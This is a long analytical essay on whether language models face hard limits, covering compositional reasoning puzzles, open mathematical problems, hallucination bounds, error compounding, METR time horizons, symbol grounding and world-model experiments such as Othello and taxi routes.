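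The Tower of Hanoi collapse is a soft limit, because engineering can fix it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used fairly small models with no extended reasoning. Each call produced a single move from the current position, and they repeated the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one move was far enough ahead. They decided in advance how to divide the task into steps, so their result concerns reliable execution, not planning.

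In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible, and scored the models as having failed them. The team has since dropped those puzzles, but replies that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that three pairs need only 11 crossings. The same models could make the 31 moves needed for five discs in the Tower of Hanoi, so the length of the solution cannot explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings.

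Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and it also succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair version is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. This looks like ordinary difficulty with search, which people have too.

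### Problems nobody had solved

Since then AI systems have solved much harder problems. Patel recalls that in 2024 models could solve barely any problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and that by 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Still, competition questions have known answers, and similar ones may appear in the training data. Solving open problems is better evidence, because no existing text contains the solution.

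The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow obeying them could break down by developing a singularity in finite time. The question became one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal system that such a flow can break down. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September with a version in Lean. The system used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

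Patel writes of hundreds of important results on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had tried for decades to answer, and credits the systems' persistence and capacity to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel grants that progress has been skewed towards easily verified work, such as finding counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes proof fits that description, since a flow that breaks down is a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth.

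These results refute the claim that LLM-based systems cannot combine familiar pieces into long, correct and new arguments. This holds even if every technique in the proofs was in the training data, because the claim was that models would fail to put known pieces together in an order nobody had used before.

A better objection is that the systems searched on a huge scale. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for about a century in total, and most of their attempts may have been bad. That could well be true, and it would mean that reasoning on new problems is still expensive. It would not mean that the reasoning is absent. A proof with 100 steps and ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, so a search that does not choose its steps well will never find one. (Whether these systems can also invent new concepts is a different matter, and Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes,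 sees little evidence of it so far.)

Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers could also argue that the successes confirm that reasoning needs symbols, since a chain of thought consists of symbols and Lean is a symbol system. They would then be defending their theory of the mind but giving up the claim that the need for symbols limits LLMs. If a language model can get the symbols it needs by writing them down, that need does not keep LLM-based systems from general intelligence.

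### Uneven failures

The weaker claim that models fail at some simple unfamiliar tasks, despite succeeding at much harder ones, still holds. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* collected examples from early 2025. In one, several models had to rearrange tiles on a small board in as few moves as possible. They made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum when 15 were enough. But when Claude was first asked how to approach such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm, then wrote the code and found the 15-move solution.

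The blogger expected companies to fix these particular failures and said that success on the same tasks would not be evidence of progress towards AGI. Asking for fresh tasks is fair, since developers can train on any published list. But success on fresh tasks must then count as evidence, and few tasks are fresher than an open problem in mathematics.

Current models still have such gaps. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) put models in 50 small mazes without telling them how the objects worked. A coloured key opens the door of the same colour, and a switch on the floor opens a gate somewhere else. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch and gate, so all 18 successes came from the 30 attempts at the other mazes. In an earlier round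 with three other models, the player stood on a working switch in 38 of 105 attempts without using it to open the gate. The paper attributes the difference to the matching colours, which show what a key does, whereas models have to experiment to find out what a switch does.

The maze result is good evidence that these models have a gap under these conditions, but weak evidence about its cause. The models received the current state of the maze only as a picture, along with a text summary of earlier events, so they had to work out what an action had done by comparing pictures. The test was meant to measure that inference, but this choice lowers the scores. In trials with earlier models, removing the text description of the current state cut the number of solved mazes from 27 out of 45 to 5. Explaining the mechanisms in the prompt did not raise the score in those trials, which is odd if the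 main problem is discovering what they do. On ARC-AGI-3, which also comes without instructions, Astra's score depended heavily on the surrounding software.

Professional tasks show a similar unevenness. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gave agents 56 research tasks and found that most of their failures did not come from wrong calculations or missing knowledge of physics. One typical failure was not identifying which source of error mattered most. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), people classified 74 failures by the three best models. The largest group, 22 of them, were non-numerical reasoning errors, and none involved tool use. These counts do not show how often the models make mistakes.

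Experiments on training suggest why such gaps appear. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to build binary search trees, which store smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right. The training transferred only weakly to a version for points with two coordinates, which also requires splitting the points along one coordinate at a time. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that models that knew the individual operations still had to practise combining them before they could use them in longer, unseen combinations. When the researchers left one operation out of the combinations used in reinforcement learning, performance on longer problems that needed it fell, and it largely recovered when they put the operation back. In a parallel test with rules for reusing intermediate results, short combinations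 worked better than long ones.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network does not become systematic automatically, but it can learn to be, at least within a family of problems it has been trained on, so the limit is soft. How much the limit matters for AGI depends on how often a system encounters combinations too different from its training examples for it to handle, and on how many examples it then needs to learn them.

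## False statements and the accumulation of errors

A system that combines familiar pieces in a new order still has to get nearly all of them right. Language models make confident false statements, and in a long task they have many chances to make one that ruins the result. Some researchers have argued that both problems follow from how the models are built. Their arguments predict error rates, whereas the diagonal proofs do not quantify how often a model is wrong.

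### Why a pretrained model invents birthdays

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn spelling or addition from examples, because the same rules cover new cases, but no rule connects a name with a date of birth.

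*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already worked out how often a model can be expected to invent facts of this kind. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. So if the same writers produced more text, about 20% of their new birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates those writers faithfully will make such statements equally often. It can only guess these birthdays from 365 dates, so nearly 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

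Kalai and colleagues made this precise. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain, and δ is based on a weak version of this test, applied to generated text. In the example, s is 0.2, m is 364 and N is 100 million, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of its birthday statements wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that would get at most 20.1% wrong, so the bound is nearly exact.

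The original bound was much weaker for birthdays. It subtracted 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, instead of 2/m. That term is 0.82 here, which cancels the entire 20%. The original bound was better suited to facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

### Generating and judging statements

Kalai and colleagues derive a broader result, for errors of every kind, from the link between making statements and judging them. Imagine a true-or-false quiz. Half of the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random from the set E of all plausible ones. A language model can take the quiz by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods. If it gets a fraction q of the items wrong, then its error rate when it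 generates text satisfies

err ≥ 2q − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of true statements.

Suppose there are 1,000 falsehoods and 10 truths, and the model accepts 50 of the falsehoods, meaning it gives each a probability above 1/1,000. Together, those 50 make up more than 5% of what the model generates. Suppose it also rejects truths that make up 10% of the training text. If δ is zero, the statements it rejects must make up 10% of its own output too. The rejected truths can supply at most 1%, because there are at most 10 of them, each with a probability of 1/1,000 or less. The other 9% must be falsehoods, which brings the error rate to at least 14%. The formula gives the same figure. The model misclassified 5% of the false items and 10% of the true ones, so 2q is 15%, and subtracting the 1% ratio of truths to falsehoods leaves 14%.

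For a stranger's birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so it rejects every date and gets half the quiz wrong. The formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, which is what guessing produces.

### How a system can avoid the bound

Neither paper concludes that language models must make false statements. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it imitates human text so badly that δ is too large for the bound to require any errors. The 2025 theorem allows "I don't know" in the training text, but a calibrated model abstains only as often as human writers do, which is much less often than it lacks the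 answer.

Pretraining favours calibration because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training may not preserve that calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

The bound also applies only to facts that the model can neither work out nor look up. It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, or errors about facts that appear many times in training. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so invented references, such as the court cases that led to a $5,000 fine for some lawyers, need another explanation. *Innovation* (2026) also notes that the framework, oddly, has no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even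 if that statement is a correct new theorem.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess when unsure, even after further training, because developers train them towards tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that says so when unsure. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose an average of 1 point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to abstain.

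Models differ widely in how often they abstain. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for models without web search. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%, so it made about a third as many false statements with nearly as many correct answers. Two months later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models gave a wrong answer when they failed to give the right one. The figure was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the most correct answers in the test, and 26% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

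So the bound is hard for a calibrated base model working from memory and soft for an LLM-based system. To avoid it, the system has to leave some questions unanswered or spend time looking things up, as people do when asked for a stranger's birthday.

### The compounding formula

The best-known argument about long outputs comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he began presenting it in talks in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01, this is about 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded that models which generate one token at a time are doomed without a major redesign.

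The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three premises:

- The error rate e is the same at every step.
- Errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely.
- No mistake is ever repaired.

The third is false of models that reason in writing, since they often notice and correct their mistakes. If they catch and fix nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and success at 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But correcting a fixed share of errors only postpones the decline, and at 1,000 steps success is back down to 37%. Raising it to 90% at that length would require the model to catch and fix 99 errors in 100.

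Catching more errors can take relatively little extra computation. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and software runs every step several times and takes the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, three runs reduce the error rate to about 0.03%, and eleven runs reduce it to less than one in two billion. At that rate, a task of a million steps succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, whereas it would almost certainly fail without voting. Eleven runs take eleven times as much computation per step, which is modest for that improvement. Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi.

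Voting requires someone to divide the task into steps whose answers software can compare. It also fails when the runs make the same mistake. If a model consistently subtracts the small kiwis from Oliver's total, a vote among eleven runs will produce the wrong answer.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested the other two premises with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Accuracy fell over successive turns, so the error rate was not constant.

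Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To find out whether the models' own mistakes also contributed, Sinha and colleagues edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This makes sense for a network trained to continue text in the way it began, since a page full of wrong sums will probably be followed by more wrong sums. LeCun's formula is too optimistic here because it treats errors as independent.

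Larger models showed the effect too, but models that reasoned before each answer did not. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. The self-reinforcement of errors therefore looks like another soft limit, at least on a task this simple.

Sinha and colleagues also solved the compounding formula for the number of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing about 0.69/(1 − p) steps without a mistake. That comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. This improvement in accuracy would look negligible on a test of single steps.

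### How METR measures time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so the evaluator METR measures their length by the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

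METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks takes the average time of the successful attempts. It then gives each task to the model six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

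tₚ = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For p = 0.8 the bracketed term equals 1/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and β = 1 would have an 80% horizon of two hours.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task requires, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The failure rate is estimated from results on whole tasks, so it already accounts for any errors the agent repairs. In this model, the 80% horizon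 is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

The table compares this prediction with METR's figures. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the Claude Mythos figures come from the July 2026 blog post on current limitations. The other three sets come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failure is constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
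|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos | 17 hours | 5.5 hours | 3 hours |

All five models fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies, and by METR's curve they fail less often on very long ones. The curve predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed on about 40% of 24-hour tasks, while the half-life model predicts 25%. METR's choice of curve may explain some of the mismatch, but GPT-5's results are direct evidence that failures do not simply accumulate with time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Accumulated bad luck would have produced mixed results on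 almost every task, so most of its failures depended on which task it was given.

### How far to trust the horizons

The figures for the strongest models are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the best models already solve most of its tasks. In January Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction was much too low. METR reported in January 2026 that it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged test. The other times are estimates. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which includes the 17-hour figure for Claude Mythos.

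Independent checks suggest that the growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

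*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty again rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the finding is no reason to dismiss the recent gains.

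METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks. Applied to Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while the blog post's figure for Claude Mythos is four minutes. These estimates are too uncertain to establish a twelvefold gain in reliability.

### How quickly reliability is improving

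METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Between GPT-5, listed by METR in August 2025, and Claude Mythos, listed in May 2026, the 50% and 80% horizons both grew about sevenfold, doubling about every three months. Reliability has thus kept pace with task length, as METR expected.

METR then began to run out of hard tasks, and in its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It reported that the model misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. Voting on individual steps would not fix these weaknesses. In its November 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR found another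 substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

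Results from everyday work are less impressive. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) presents data on how OpenAI's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

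Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with the benchmark trend. Naam converts scores on another index into METR's units and estimates that the best model had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

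The comparison is a useful corrective, but the ratio of 133 probably exaggerates the gap. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of requests were impossible or too vague, even a flawless agent would only just reach 80%, and an agent with any other failures would have no 80% horizon. The 50% figures are less sensitive to this problem. OpenAI's 46% suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours on its own research work, well short of the 17 hours that Claude Mythos had reached on METR's tidier tasks months earlier.

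Neither the statistical bound nor the compounding formula makes unreliability a hard limit on LLM-based systems. Where software can check each step, reliability is mostly a matter of cost. On longer tasks with clear criteria for success, reliability has been improving quickly, with horizons doubling every three to seven months depending on the period. It is improving more slowly in ordinary work, where a system may misread what somebody wants and then carry out the wrong task correctly. Those failures matter most for an economic definition of AGI. Under a definition based on one educated adult, a system could misread instructions as often as a person does and still qualify.

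## Learning from text without contact with the world

A language model may misread a request because it lacks knowledge that people get from seeing and handling things. Critics of language models often merge three claims: that text alone cannot give words meaning; that text alone cannot give a usable model of physical events, such as a cup falling off a table; and that intelligence requires a body. These claims need separate evidence. A system might correctly predict that the cup will break without understanding the word "cup" in any deep sense, and a person who has never been able to lift a cup can still understand the word.

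### Words defined by other words

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, whose definitions lead to more characters again. The argument runs:

1. A symbol system handles symbols purely by their shape, according to explicit rules.
2. Within such a system, only other symbols can explain a symbol.
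3. A chain of explanations that never leaves the symbols cannot give any of them a meaning.
4. Any meaning the symbols have therefore comes from outside, as the meaning of a printed book comes from its readers.

Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses. A learner stores sensory impressions of horses, extracts the features that distinguish horses from mules, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Even on this theory, most words can be learned from text, because descriptions can define new words using ones the learner already knows. Somebody who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" without seeing a zebra.

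*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI. He proposed using neural networks to learn the sensory features. But a network trained only on text receives only tokens, so the dictionary problem still seems to apply to it.

The usual reply rejects step 3 on the grounds that meaning lies partly in the relations between concepts. Those relations carry enough information to translate many words without a dictionary or translated texts. In 2017, Alexis Conneau and colleagues took word vectors learned separately from English and Spanish text and rotated one set until its overall shape matched the other. The Spanish word closest to an English word was then a correct translation about 80% of the time. For English and Chinese, the figure was about a third. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models trained on different kinds of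 data also converge on a common arrangement of concepts, which suggests that text can reveal some of the structure that perception does.

The relations between words don't fully determine what the words refer to. If a text says only that north is opposite south and that east is a quarter turn clockwise from north, a reader could rotate the whole compass without contradicting the text. A few fixed points remove the ambiguity. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed in 2022 that a large language model, given a few examples of direction words in a small grid, could apply other direction words correctly, even in rotated grids. This resembles Harnad's solution, except that the model had learned most of the structure before it received any fixed points.

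### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated Harnad's problem for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can keep up small talk. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it cannot give useful advice. Their argument has these premises:

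- The meaning of an expression is its link to what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
- A system trained only on text receives the expressions but not the intentions or the things.
- The expressions alone do not contain enough information to recover the link.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, explains that the octopus in their thought experiment might fool people for a while, but more complicated questions are supposed to expose it.

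The conclusion about meaning follows almost directly from the definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that a system that handles only expressions by definition does not understand, however well it answers. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) adds that an octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already have some idea of what communication is.

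The prediction about bears is easier to test, and it has held up badly for language models. GPT-2 gave nonsensical advice about the bear in 2020, but current models routinely answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus overheard only two people, while a language model is trained on text from millions, many of whom wrote about bears and sticks. But they would then be conceding that enough text can supply the practical knowledge the octopus lacked. Their argument about meaning may still hold as a philosophical claim, but it no longer identifies any task that a model must fail.

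The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) notes that people cite the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as evidence that language is the best route to machine intelligence, and it calls language models "far more grounded than critics expected". Keller's case is good evidence that intelligence does not require sight or hearing. But it is not evidence that intelligence can do without all the senses, because she learned her first words by touch, while water ran over her hand.

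### Language and thought in the brain

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review evidence from brain damage and brain scans. Some people with severe damage to their language abilities cannot find words or build sentences but can still do mathematics, reason about causes, plan, and work out what somebody else believes. In brain scans, a set of areas in the left hemisphere responds when people read, hear or produce language, but not when they solve non-linguistic problems. Other areas, called the multiple demand network, respond to mathematics, new problems and computer code. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

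Watumull disagrees in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. The evidence from brain damage is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that view, at least in adults, though children might still need language to acquire some abilities.

Evidence that the human brain handles language and reasoning separately supports the conclusion that fluent sentences do not prove good reasoning behind them. It does not show that a model of language cannot be a model of thought, as people sometimes infer, because it does not show what a network can learn from text. People write with their whole brains, including the parts that do mathematics, so a network that predicts the next line of a proof has to predict the product of that mathematical work. Nor does an artificial network have to share the brain's division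 of labour. People understand computer code mainly with the multiple demand network, which is separate from the brain's language areas, yet language models learned to write code by predicting tokens.

### What an Othello model knows about the board

The term "world model" has several meanings, and Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". In experiments on sequence models, it usually means an internal representation of the situation that produced the input. After a series of chess moves, for instance, the situation is the position of the pieces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a world model as a set of states Φ and a function φ that maps each input x to a state φ(x). In robotics, the term usually means something that predicts how the state will change after an action.

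In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 grid and flip the opposing discs they trap. The model received only lists of moves, such as "C4", without the rules or a picture of the board. The next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

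The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal vectors. At the best layer, the probe's error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a model with random weights. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, so they also altered the vectors to change one disc on the internal board. The model's list of legal moves then contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with about 2.7 if it had ignored the change. The method also worked for positions that no legal game could reach.

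This is strong evidence that predicting tokens can produce a representation of something the tokens never show. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the representation is simpler than it first appeared when the probe classifies pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

### Taxi routes and detours

Predicting legal moves is a weak test, however. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A model that picks columns at random has learned nothing about the game, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations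 after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should allow it after that one and not the other.

They applied these tests to models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. The table gives the results, including the share of routes that still reached the destination legally.

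| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Score for treating the same state alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| 50% chance | 0% | 97% |
| 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route model found the true shortest path 97% of the time, so it would have seemed to have an accurate map of the city to a user who never met a closed road. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects about a third of routes. The model's success rate under that condition was 69%, which suggests that almost any detour made it fail. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, even that map contained impossible streets.

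But the random-walk model handled detours well, which counts against the idea that predicting tokens caused the failure. A model trained only on shortest routes has never seen a driver go off course. (The random-walk model was also larger and had about 30 times as many routes, so variety may not fully explain its success.) Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Model design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that using 48 layers instead of 12 helped substantially on the taxi task, as the theory of state tracking would predict.

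Real language models had a similar weakness on logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike, so correct answers do not guarantee a consistent underlying representation.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

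The researchers then trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if the model had organized its knowledge around masses and distances, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and none resembled Newton's law, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

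*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the tokens. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector. Neighbouring bins therefore began unrelated, and training only partly restored their order. In tests on simple waves, doubling the number of bins made the internal map about 2.5 times worse, while doubling the data made it about 2.2 times better.

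Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the model continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up, and limited attention to the last few positions. With the first two changes the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. With the third it developed internal representations of Newton's force. Limiting attention is a broad hint, since Newton's equations determine the next position from just the two before it, and a scientist facing an unknown law would not know which hint to give. The result still shows that transformers can learn a force law from prediction, and that the earlier failure was a soft limit. (Whether a language model could invent such a concept unprompted is a separate matter.)

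### LeCun's case against text

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which has raised more than a billion dollars to build world models. A world model, as he uses the term, lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). Besides his argument that errors compound, he has two main arguments that language models lack this ability and will not acquire it from text.

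One argument compares a model's training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes over that time. A large language model may train on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need several hundred thousand years to read that much text. A small child has received as much data through the eyes as the model has from nearly all public text.

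The estimate is rough, and an earlier version that assumed ten times as much data per nerve fibre put the child about fifty times ahead. A bigger problem is that bytes do not measure useful information, because one second's view of a kitchen is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence, though they have touch and hearing. The comparison shows that text is a small part of the world's available data, but not that the rest is necessary.

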